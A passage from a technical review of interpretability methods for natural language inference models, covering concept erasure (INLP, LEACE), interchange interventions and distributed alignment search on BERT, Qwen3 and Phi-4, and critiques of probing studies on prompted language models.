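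Stopping INLP earlier does not necessarily help. In a synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues used INLP to try to remove sentence length from the vectors of a model whose predictions did not depend on it. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length altered the model's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points in one dataset.

Adversarial training, which trains the main model to defeat a probe, had related problems. On MultiNLI, it reduced the model's reliance on negation but did not eliminate it. The probe's accuracy also levelled off well above 50%. This is expected even after perfect removal of the negation information, because negation and contradiction are correlated in the data, so recognising contradictions helps predict negation.

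NLI-XY largely avoids the problem of correlation because its two properties are independent by construction. Most properties of ordinary NLI data, including negation, are not guaranteed to be independent of other properties. If accuracy drops after one of them is removed, that may only mean that the probe's directions overlapped with other information the head used.

### More precise methods of removal

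Deleting fewer directions can limit the damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces the repeated probes with a single projection based on averages. For monotonicity, the method averages the vectors of upward contexts and, separately, those of downward contexts, then deletes the direction from one average to the other.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual kinds of training loss, if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the property. Of all the linear ways to equalise those averages, the LEACE method changes the vectors least:

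x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of the vectors. The matrix W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, Q keeps only the directions correlated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a property with two values, LEACE deletes at most one direction.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on BERT's word prediction with all three methods. Each cell gives accuracy after deleting the property, then after deleting as many random directions, in per cent:

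| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For dependency labels, INLP made 779 projections in vectors of only 768 numbers, so random deletions unsurprisingly did just as much damage. The other two methods deleted 41 directions. Their results support the original conclusion that BERT uses dependency labels to predict words, but the drop is 7 to 15 points instead of 85. These figures come from a single run.

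A more precise removal method can also change where a property seems to matter. When *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing for parts of speech, INLP had its greatest effect at BERT's sixth layer, while LEACE had its greatest effect at the eleventh. INLP deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE.

For NLI, the main advantage of LEACE is its guarantee. If researchers used it to delete the entailment label just before the head's final matrix, the average score for each answer would be the same for entailed and non-entailed pairs. An accuracy that stayed at 78% would then be very hard to explain, though not strictly impossible, because linear scores with equal averages can still carry information about the label, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. If they deleted the label before the tanh step, the guarantee would not cover what RoBERTa's head can do, because tanh is nonlinear.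 *Shielded Representations* (2023) removes information with nonlinear probes, which might suit such a head better, but *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors.

LEACE does not solve the problem of correlated properties either. If pairs with negation words are more often contradictions, the average vectors with and without negation will also differ in their evidence of contradiction, and LEACE will remove some of that evidence. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a later method called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. This protects useful information, but if a model uses negation to recognise contradictions, SPLINCE may also preserve part of what the deletion should have removed, which could hide the effect that amnesic probing tries to measure.

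Another option is to change the property's value instead of deleting it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. They trained separate probes to measure how completely each method had altered the encoding of the subject's number, on a scale from 0 to 1. INLP, which deletes the property, scored 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but moves the vector to the other side of their boundaries, scored 1.00. AlterRep disturbed a second property only slightly more than INLP did.

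The comparison may be somewhat unfair to INLP, because the probes used to evaluate it were never trained on vectors without a grammatical number. But Canby and colleagues see this as a problem with deletion itself, since no English sentence corresponds to such a vector. The same problem arises when monotonicity is deleted in NLI-XY, where every context is either upward or downward. A vector changed from upward to downward can at least resemble one the model would compute for a real sentence, and natural logic predicts which label the model should then give.

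## Exchanging internal states between inputs

The easiest way to get a realistic vector with a different value of some property is to run the model on another sentence that has that value. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two inputs, the base and the source. They copy an internal vector from the source run into the base run, then let the model finish the base run. If the vector encodes a property that the model uses, the answer to the base should change as if the base had the source's value of that property. Many papers call this activation patching.

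### How BERT handles "not"

Geiger, Richardson and Potts used interchange interventions on BERT in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They wanted to know whether the model follows a simple algorithm from natural logic:

1. Work out whether the word in the premise is more specific or more general than its replacement in the hypothesis.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse that relation. Otherwise, keep it.

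The label is entailment if the result is "more specific" and neutral if it is "more general".

To test this, they wrote Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a set of 2,678 pairs based on SNLI sentences. They took a noun from a sentence, replaced it with more general and more specific words from WordNet, and used each resulting pair in both directions. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", while the reverse pair is neutral. In 1,202 pairs, "not" applies to the replaced word, and the other 1,476 have no such negation. All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a model's failure.

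A BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI labelled 94.4% of the pairs without negation correctly, but only 2.2% of the negated ones. That is far below the 50% that guessing would give, because BERT gave nearly all the negated pairs the label they would have had without "not". Adding MultiNLI to the training data hardly changed the results, even though it has about 18,000 examples with negation in both sentences and SNLI has only 38, so a lack of such examples probably doesn't explain the errors.

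Geiger, Richardson and Potts then fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated pairs and tested it on negated pairs with different swapped words. Accuracy on the negated pairs rose to 90.0%, while accuracy on SNLI fell by only 0.3 points. BERT had evidently learned something more general than a list of word pairs to reverse, but it was impossible to tell from its answers alone whether it computed the lexical relation as a separate step.

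### Probes at 36 locations, exchanges at one

Linear probes decoded the relation with high accuracy and high selectivity at 34 of 36 locations in the fine-tuned model. These locations were the vectors for three tokens (CLS and the two swapped words) at each of the 12 layers, and the only exceptions were the CLS vectors of the first two layers. The probe results therefore rule out almost none of the locations where BERT might store the relation for later use.

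An exchange makes a more specific prediction. Suppose the base and source are as follows:

| | Swapped words | Contains "not"? | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | plants → flowers (more general → more specific) | Yes | Entailment |
| Source | pugs → dogs (more specific → more general) | No | Entailment |
| Base with the source's relation | More specific → more general | Yes | Neutral |

Both inputs are entailments, yet the exchange should produce "neutral". A vector that held only the source's final answer would fail this test.

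Write BERT(i; L ← j) for the model's answer to input i after it receives the vector at location L from input j, and A(i; rel ← j) for the algorithm's answer to i with j's lexical relation. BERT follows the algorithm on a set of examples S if

BERT(i; L ← j) = A(i; rel ← j) for every i and j in S.

Testing every pair of MoNLI examples takes about seven million exchanges per location. This was too much computation to do at all 36 locations, so Geiger, Richardson and Potts tried a sample of exchanges at each and picked the most promising location, the vector of the hypothesis word at layer 3. They ran all seven million exchanges there and searched for sets of examples within which every exchange gave the predicted answer. The largest sets had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. They do not overlap, so together they cover 245 examples, about 9% of MoNLI.

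If each exchange had produced a random answer, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. This rules out chance, but the comparison is lenient because exchanges between similar sentences are likely to have similar effects. An exchange that does nothing also counts as correct whenever the two inputs have the same relation. The search therefore required each set to include both relations, and many exchanges within each set did change the answer.

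The set of 98 examples involves only 13 of MoNLI's 69 more specific words. Geiger, Richardson and Potts see this as a sign that the set forms a coherent region of meaning. The narrow vocabulary also limits the conclusion, since a representation that works only among related words is not a general algorithm. Geiger and colleagues caution that the small sets do not show that BERT departs from the algorithm on other examples. BERT might store the relation at different locations for different inputs, or in part of a vector, and their search may have missed larger sets.

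### Algorithms as hypotheses about networks

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this test into a general method. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its intermediate variables to a location in the network, and check whether exchanging values between inputs has the same effect in both. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that still predicts the effects of interventions.

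For example, a network that adds three numbers might first add x and y, then add z. A researcher can test this by running the network on (1, 2, 3) and inserting the vector thought to hold x + y from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the vector does hold x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues also describe an adding network for which a probe would be misleading. One hidden unit holds x + y, another holds z, and a third holds the full sum, but the output depends only on the third. A probe decodes x + y perfectly from the first unit, but exchanging that unit's value doesn't change the output.

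They applied the method to MQNLI, a dataset of artificial sentences with several quantifiers. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". A natural-logic algorithm assigns the labels by working out the relation between each pair of corresponding phrases and combining the results. BERT reached 88.5% on the hardest version, compared with 46.3% for a bidirectional LSTM.

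For each phrase relation, Geiger and colleagues ran a million exchanges per location among 1,000 examples and again looked for the largest consistent set. They found sizeable sets in BERT for almost every relation, and much smaller ones in the LSTM. Probes could decode the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location, and measuring selectivity did not change that result. Exchanges succeeded at only a few locations, and worked best at the layer-4 vector of the adjective in the premise's object. The main advantage of exchanges over probing is that they can distinguish locations where a property is merely decodable from those where changing it alters the answer as predicted.

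The result is weaker evidence about ordinary NLI training because Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT on labelled pairs of phrases from each sentence pair. Without these, its test accuracy was only 54.5%. BERT may therefore have learned the algorithm's intermediate steps because the training data contained their answers. The largest-set measure is also lenient, since it selects examples after the results are known and needs only one exchange in the set where the algorithm predicts a changed answer. Later studies usually report interchange intervention accuracy instead, the share of all tested exchanges that produce the predicted answer.

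### Learning which directions to exchange

Copying a whole vector copies everything else it encodes along with the property being studied, while copying only some of its numbers may split a property that the network spreads over several of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates the second problem with a toy network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the units' values add up to more than 1.8.

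| | Hidden units | Sum | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base: inputs (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
| Source: inputs (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |
| Base with the source's first hidden unit | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the source's first input, exchanged along the rotated axis | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true". Exchanging values along the rotated axis produces this change, but exchanging the first hidden unit does not, even though the network solves the task perfectly and uses both inputs.

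Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method introduced in that paper, learns which directions to exchange. If h_b and h_s are the base and source vectors, the altered vector is

h′ = h_b + BBᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where the columns of B are k directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The vector h′ takes its values along those directions from the source and everything else from the base. Gradient descent adjusts B to make the model's answer after each exchange match the algorithm's prediction, while the model's own weights stay fixed. An earlier method, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), uses the same kind of objective to change the model itself, so that it comes to follow the algorithm.

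On MoNLI, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to the CLS vector of a BERT that they had fine-tuned until it labelled every training and test example correctly. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, with 256 of the vector's 768 dimensions for each variable:

| What the exchanged directions should hold | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation and the lexical relation, as two variables | 67 | 100 | 86 |
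| The lexical relation | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| The identity of one swapped word | 88 | 96 | 88 |

These are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to learn the directions. Replacing the learned directions with the closest individual numbers in the vector brought accuracy down to between 47% and 51%, no better than guessing. (The paper also compares DAS with a brute-force search, but the MoNLI figures for it are identical to those for another task, which is probably a copying error.)

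At layer 9, the algorithm predicts the effect of every exchange. The score for the identity of a single word is almost as high, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched for word identity within the directions they had found for the lexical relation. Half of those directions were enough to exchange a word's identity with 98% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the directions represent the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. Copying "pugs" and "dogs" into another example also copies their relation, so 100% accuracy did not show that BERT had computed the relation by layer 9.

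The same check gave the opposite result in a small network that takes two pairs of objects and reports whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They found directions that represent whether the objects in one pair are equal. Searching those directions for the identity of an object did no better than guessing, so that network does seem to represent equality itself.

High scores need a baseline because DAS, given enough dimensions to search, can find directions that partly control a network that has learned nothing. On untrained versions of the equality network, DAS raised accuracy above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, but not when the layer was small.

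### Negation in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) applied DAS to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, without fine-tuning them for the task. Each prompt gives one or three assumptions and a claim, and the model answers T (must be true), F (must be false) or U (cannot be determined).

The hypothesis is that the models solve this with two intermediate variables. Event matching, m, is 1 if an assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. Relative polarity, ρ, is the product of the two sentences' polarities, where an affirmative sentence counts as +1 and a negated one as −1. The product mρ is then +1 when the answer is true, −1 when it is false and 0 when it is unknown.

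| Assumption | Claim | m | ρ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | +1 | True |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 | False |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceB | 0 | −1 | Unknown |

When one of three assumptions matched the claim, Qwen3-8B answered 98.9% of prompts correctly and Phi-4 Mini answered 89.4%. Adding or removing "did not" in the matching assumption shifted Qwen's preference between T and F 37 times as much as doing so in another assumption, and Phi's 15 times as much. The task is not trivial for models of this size, since four of the seven that Doan and colleagues tried scored below 60% when no event matched.

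### Single exchanges

Doan and colleagues learned 64 directions for each variable at every second layer, at the last token of the claim and at the token after "Answer:". They also designed controls to identify which variable the directions carry. For example, if the source reverses both polarities, its correct answer is the same as the base's. Copying only the claim's polarity should nevertheless reverse the base's answer. The scores below are the lowest accuracy on any of the controls for that variable, at the best layer, in per cent:

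| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Event matching | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |

The pattern fits a computation in stages. The separate polarities can be exchanged where the model reads the claim but much less so at the answer, while relative polarity can be exchanged at both points. The directions for relative polarity also work for wordings that Doan and colleagues did not use to find them. When they copied from prompts with "did not" into prompts with "never", "failed to" and other forms, accuracy was at least 98.3%.

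The near-perfect scores for relative polarity may have a simpler explanation, which is that the directions hold only the true/false decision. Whenever the events match, agreement means true and disagreement means false, so such directions would pass every control. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that within matching contexts relative polarity is "indistinguishable from an abstract T/F decision". At the end of the claim, the answer options have not yet appeared, so the directions there cannot hold the letter T or F, but they could hold a judgment that the claim is true. Distinguishing relative polarity from that judgment would require a task that uses relative polarity for something else, such as asking whether exactly one of two unrelated sentences is negated.

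### Joint exchanges and a failure to transfer

To see whether the two variables work together, Doan and colleagues started from prompts in which no assumption matched the claim, so that the correct answer was U. They copied event matching from a prompt with a match and relative polarity from another prompt without one. If the model combines the two, it should now answer T or F according to the copied polarity. The table gives the share of exchanges that reached the target answer, in per cent:

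| Model | Target | Better of the two single exchanges | Joint exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 Mini | False | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini | True | 12.5 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | False | 0.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | True | 2.8 | 98.5 |

The two sets of directions clearly interact. Another experiment, however, casts doubt on whether the copied polarity keeps its meaning. Here every base had a matching assumption, and Doan and colleagues exchanged only relative polarity. These are the results at the end of the claim, in per cent:

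| Does the source have a match? | Source's relative polarity | Expected effect on the answer | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Same as base | Unchanged | 85.5 | 98.4 |
| Yes | Opposite | Reversed | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| No | Same as base | Unchanged | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| No | Opposite | Reversed | 99.6 | 99.9 |

Copying from a source without a match usually reversed the answer, whatever the source's relative polarity. This is probably because whenever the training data for the directions paired a base that had a match with a source that did not, the source had the opposite polarity and the target was a reversal. Nothing in training therefore favored directions that could also leave the answer unchanged. Doan and colleagues note that training included no pairs of this kind with the same polarity, and that other directions might transfer better. The models may also compute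 relative polarity only when an event matches, since they do not need it to answer U.

This failure also weakens the joint result. Exchanging event matching alone should give the answer implied by the base's own polarities, and it did so at least 88% of the time in the single-exchange tests. In the joint test, the same exchange gave the target answer at most 12.5% of the time. The target must therefore usually have been the opposite of what the base's own polarities implied, so directions that simply reverse the answer could have passed. For this reason, Doan and colleagues do not claim that the models multiply the two variables or represent relative polarity in the same way with and without a match.

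### Transfer to MultiNLI

They then reused the same directions on 620 examples derived from MultiNLI: 155 groups of four, covering every combination of affirmative and negated premise and hypothesis. For unknown answers they added 101 groups in which the label was always U. Phi-4 Mini labelled only 54.8% of the 620 examples correctly, and Qwen3-8B 80.2%. The exchanges at the answer token worked better than these accuracies might suggest (in per cent):

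| Exchange | Expected effect | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same relative polarity | Preference between T and F stays the same | 84.2 | 94.6 |
| Opposite relative polarity | Preference between T and F reverses | 84.6 | 91.4 |
| Event matching, match → no match | Answer becomes U | 88.9 | 77.9 |
| Event matching, no match → match | Answer becomes T or F | 65.7 | 63.9 |

The directions for relative polarity moved answers between U and T or F in only 5% to 14% of cases, so the two sets of directions have distinct effects on natural sentences too. At the end of the claim, exchanging opposite relative polarity reversed the preference in only 62.0% of cases for Phi and 41.4% for Qwen. The transfer is therefore strongest at the answer, where the directions are also most likely to hold the true/false decision.

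Doan and colleagues kept only the groups of MultiNLI examples whose labels follow the pattern that the hypothesis predicts, so the selection is favourable. The hypothesis also covers little of NLI. For example, given the assumption "No one visited PlaceA", it predicts "unknown" for the claim "John visited PlaceA" because the subjects differ, although the claim must be false.

### Can an exchange open a pathway that the model does not use?

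An exchange that changes the answer as predicted may do so through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is normally always 0. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

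Exchanging along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ has this effect:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after the exchange | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5, as it would if the input itself had been replaced, although h₃ still holds 1. Because the two inputs differ along the disconnected unit, the exchange moves the dormant unit to a value it never takes in normal use. DAS searches for any direction that produces the predicted output, so it can find this one as easily as h₃.

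To look for the same effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 Small. If a text mentions that Mary and John went shopping and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in a feed-forward layer that earlier research had found unimportant for this task. They found another in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each exchange removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name, in per cent:

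| Exchanged | Feed-forward layer: preference removed | Feed-forward layer: answers switched | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Entire vector | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a component that cannot affect the output by itself, and exchanging the entire vector did not reduce the preference. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three exchanges had similar effects, so the researchers accept that direction as faithful to the model's computation. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking the result against other evidence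 about how the model works.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations, including h₃ in the toy network. The output depends on 2h₂ + h₃, so changes in h₂ and h₃ that cancel out have no effect, and h₃ lies partly along this disconnected direction. With that part removed, the exchange changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues argue more generally that the vectors a network computes will usually vary along some directions that have no effect on later layers, so it is normal for a learned direction to have a disconnected part.

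They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because an exchange that switches 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task 91.6% of the time seems to them like a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their graded measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so none of them needs to switch it alone. They also report that on factual questions, directions in feed-forward layers often switched the answer, and that removing the disconnected part eliminated this effect.

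The reply rightly argues that a disconnected part does not prove an illusion. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units makes the suspicious direction look like the faithful one. But a correct answer after an exchange can still come from a combination of values that the model never produces, and the reply does not solve this problem. The comparison with exchanging the entire vector is more informative here, because the model did at least compute that vector for a real input.

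Both DAS studies of NLI exchanged parts of a layer's output vector rather than the inside of a feed-forward layer. This makes it less likely that the exchange activated an unused pathway, but does not rule it out, because later layers can still get information from other tokens. Doan and colleagues also tested whether the models need the directions they found. Replacing the values along them with values from random examples lowered accuracy by 35 to 64 points more than doing the same with random directions. The effect is strong, but it does not rule out an unused pathway either. In the toy network, random values along the suspicious direction would also ruin the output, even though the network normally relies on h₃ alone.

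Exchanges on a finished model also don't show what NLI training contributed. Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran theirs only after BERT had learned to handle "not". Before that, it scored 94.4% on pairs without negation, which suggests that it already used information about the swapped words and mainly had to learn when to reverse the result. Repeating the seven million exchanges on the earlier model, using only the pairs without negation, would show whether the vector at layer 3 already had that role.

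## Probes on large language models that were not trained only for inference

Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, the models in Doan and colleagues' exchange experiments, are general language models that do NLI only when a prompt asks for it. They have no classification head for the task. The last layer scores every vocabulary entry, and the answer is "entailment" only if the model generates that word. A wrong answer may mean that the model does not represent the relation between the sentences, but it may also result from a misread instruction or a bias toward one of the label words. A probe trained on thousands of labelled pairs avoids the last two problems, which gives it an advantage over prompting regardless of what the vectors encode.

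The researcher also has to decide where to probe. In these models each token's vector draws only on the tokens before it, so researchers usually probe the last token of the prompt, which can hold information about both sentences and the instruction. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* recommends probing a normalisation step about 60% of the way through a language model's layers. On average, this gave 86% of the improvement over the final layer's accuracy that the best site would have given. However, those probes used vectors averaged over all text tokens, so the advice may not hold for the last token.

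The prompt's layout, length and answer options also affect the vector, and a probe can use any of these that differ between the classes.

### Prompting and probing on the same sentence pairs

Few studies directly probe prompted models for NLI. The most detailed is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026). It tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers filtered its pretraining text for English, and Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter model trained to be multilingual. The data were SICK and its translations into Spanish, Dutch and Japanese, with 4,439 pairs for training the probes and 4,906 for testing.

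Each prompt asked for a one-word label. A linear probe at every layer predicted the correct label from that layer's representation of the last prompt token. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three labels equal weight. Probe scores are for the final layer.

| Language | Olmo, prompted | Olmo, probe | Aya, prompted | Aya, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
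| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Dutch | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Japanese | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Olmo's score of 0.17 in Japanese is well below the roughly 0.30 that choosing labels at random would give. Its F1 on neutral pairs was 0.05, although 62% of the Japanese pairs are neutral. A model that failed only to understand the sentences would probably not do so badly. Olmo more likely has trouble with the Japanese label words or the instruction, a possibility that Ramos Fernandez raises. This complicates what looks like the clearest case of a model that encodes entailment without expressing it. Ramos Fernandez also notes that a trained probe may be a more favourable way to read the vector than generating a word.

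A fairer comparison would fit a small classifier to the scores the model assigns to the three label words, using the same 4,439 training pairs. If this raised the Japanese score to about 0.8, most of the gap would come from a bias among the label words. Otherwise, there would be a better case that the vector holds information the output does not.

The thesis also includes a control task for sentence pairs, which earlier work had found hard to construct. The task gives every noun a random label and assigns each pair the label of its first noun. Selectivity was negative in the early layers and became positive around layers 10 to 12. At the final layer, it was 0.26 for English and 0.14 for Japanese in Olmo, and between 0.14 and 0.16 in Aya. The random-label probes still scored about 0.64 to 0.68 at Olmo's final layer, which shows that a linear probe can easily recover a single noun from the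 last token.

This control does not test the shortcuts that matter most on SICK. In the English version, premise and hypothesis share 61% of their words in entailed pairs and 66% in contradictory ones, but only 36% in neutral ones. Word overlap therefore helps identify neutral pairs, and negation words help distinguish entailment from contradiction. A probe on Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM reached 80.8% accuracy on SICK. That figure is not directly comparable with a macro-F1 of 0.82, but the 0.82 is hard to interpret without a similar baseline.

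Transfer between languages gives some evidence that probes do not rely on the simplest cues, because a probe that had learned to look for the English word "not" should fail in Spanish. Without retraining, probes transferred best from Olmo's middle layers, especially among English, Spanish and Dutch. At those layers, probes trained on Japanese worked in the other languages, but probes trained on the other languages did not work in Japanese. In Aya, direct transfer was erratic and often scored below always guessing the most common label. After two passes over the new language's training data, most scores rose sharply in both models, although the probe's weights hardly changed (their cosine similarity to the original weights was at least 0.998). The models may therefore encode the labels along similar directions in each language, but with different offsets. The probes could still be detecting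 overlap or negation, which a multilingual model might represent similarly in every language.

### Three reasoning types from three datasets

A prompt can also reveal which dataset an item came from. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined this problem in Qwen3-14B, using 250 items from each of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Label given to every item | Task | Options | Qwen3-14B's accuracy (%) |
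| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Draw the conclusion that follows from a passage | 4 | 73.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Answer a school science question | 4 | 93.6 |
| αNLI | Abductive | Choose the better explanation of two observations | 2 | 91.2 |

αNLI is an abductive relative of ordinary NLI. It asks which hypothesis best explains what happened, not whether a hypothesis must be true. All items used one prompt template, and the model ran with its internal "thinking" mode turned off. A linear probe on the last prompt token tried to predict the reasoning type. It was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40, under five-fold cross-validation.

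All the deductive items come from LogiQA, all the inductive ones from ARC and all the abductive ones from αNLI, so the labels for kind of reasoning and for dataset are identical. A probe for the dataset also scored 100%, but it was in effect the same as the probe for reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues are right that the score therefore cannot show whether the model has separate representations for the three kinds of reasoning or only for the three datasets.

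They go further and conclude that the separation is entirely due to format. Their main evidence is a regression that predicts each vector from the item's source dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. When they subtract the prediction and train a new probe on what is left, accuracy falls from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

The regression would have produced this result whatever the vectors encoded. Write h for an item's vector and μ for the average vector of its source. Leaving aside option count and response length, regressing on source replaces h with

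r = h − μ.

The average of r is zero for every source. Because source and reasoning type coincide, it is also zero for every reasoning type. As the theorem in *LEACE* shows, no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses. Including the other two variables does not change this. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated effects slightly, so the averages are only approximately equal.)

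Suppose, for example, that one number in the vector were a perfect indicator of reasoning type, near 5 for deduction and near −5 for abduction:

| Item | Value | Average for its source | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deductive, from LogiQA | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Deductive, from LogiQA | 4.8 | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Abductive, from αNLI | −4.8 | −5.0 | 0.2 |
| Abductive, from αNLI | −5.2 | −5.0 | −0.2 |

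The subtraction removes the indicator completely, although in this example it represents reasoning, not format. The fall to chance therefore shows that the design is confounded, not that Qwen3-14B lacks reasoning-specific structure. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove real signal, and they suggest regressing out only option count and response length in future work.

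Their other checks suggest that option count is not the main explanation. The probe was still nearly perfect when limited to the two four-option benchmarks, LogiQA and ARC. It could be picking up on the subject matter, the passage that comes with LogiQA questions, or the reasoning. They also report that option count alone predicts the reasoning type with 33.3% accuracy and describe this as partial separation. But 33.3% is chance. The figure should be about 66.7%, because two options always mean αNLI and a guess between the other two benchmarks is right half the time.

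Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, and they infer that the model uses largely the same strategy for all three. The difference from chance is small, but it is about five standard errors if all 750 responses were included. The method measures similarity between vectors for whole texts, so it could miss real differences in strategy or pick up differences in topic.

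### The steering control

Sahoo and colleagues' steering experiment does not depend on the regression. They subtracted the average vector for one reasoning type from the average for another, scaled the difference and added it to the model's vectors at layer 32 while the model generated its answer. As in amnesic probing, they used random directions as a control, here scaled to the same length.

They tested the steering direction on at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong. The model answered 40.0% of them correctly when steered along this direction, compared with an average of 31.7% when steered along 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

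With 15 questions, 40.0% is six correct answers and 31.7% is just under five. An experiment this small could detect only a very large effect, so it is weak evidence that the direction plays no role. Correcting wrong answers is also an indirect test, since a model could change its type of reasoning and still be wrong. The random directions were still worth including, because without them six corrected answers out of 15 might have looked like an impressive effect.

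### Designs that separate the property from the format

The solution is to vary the format and the property independently, as NLI-XY does with contexts and word pairs. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses this design for a task close to entailment, in which a model judges whether a conclusion follows from two premises. It combines 2 vocabularies, 48 contents, 14 families of sentence templates and 8 argument forms, which gives 10,752 items before 32 exclusions.

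The argument forms build on four patterns for a rule "if A, then B":

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | Yes |
| Not B | Not A | Yes |
| B | A | No |
| Not A | Not B | No |

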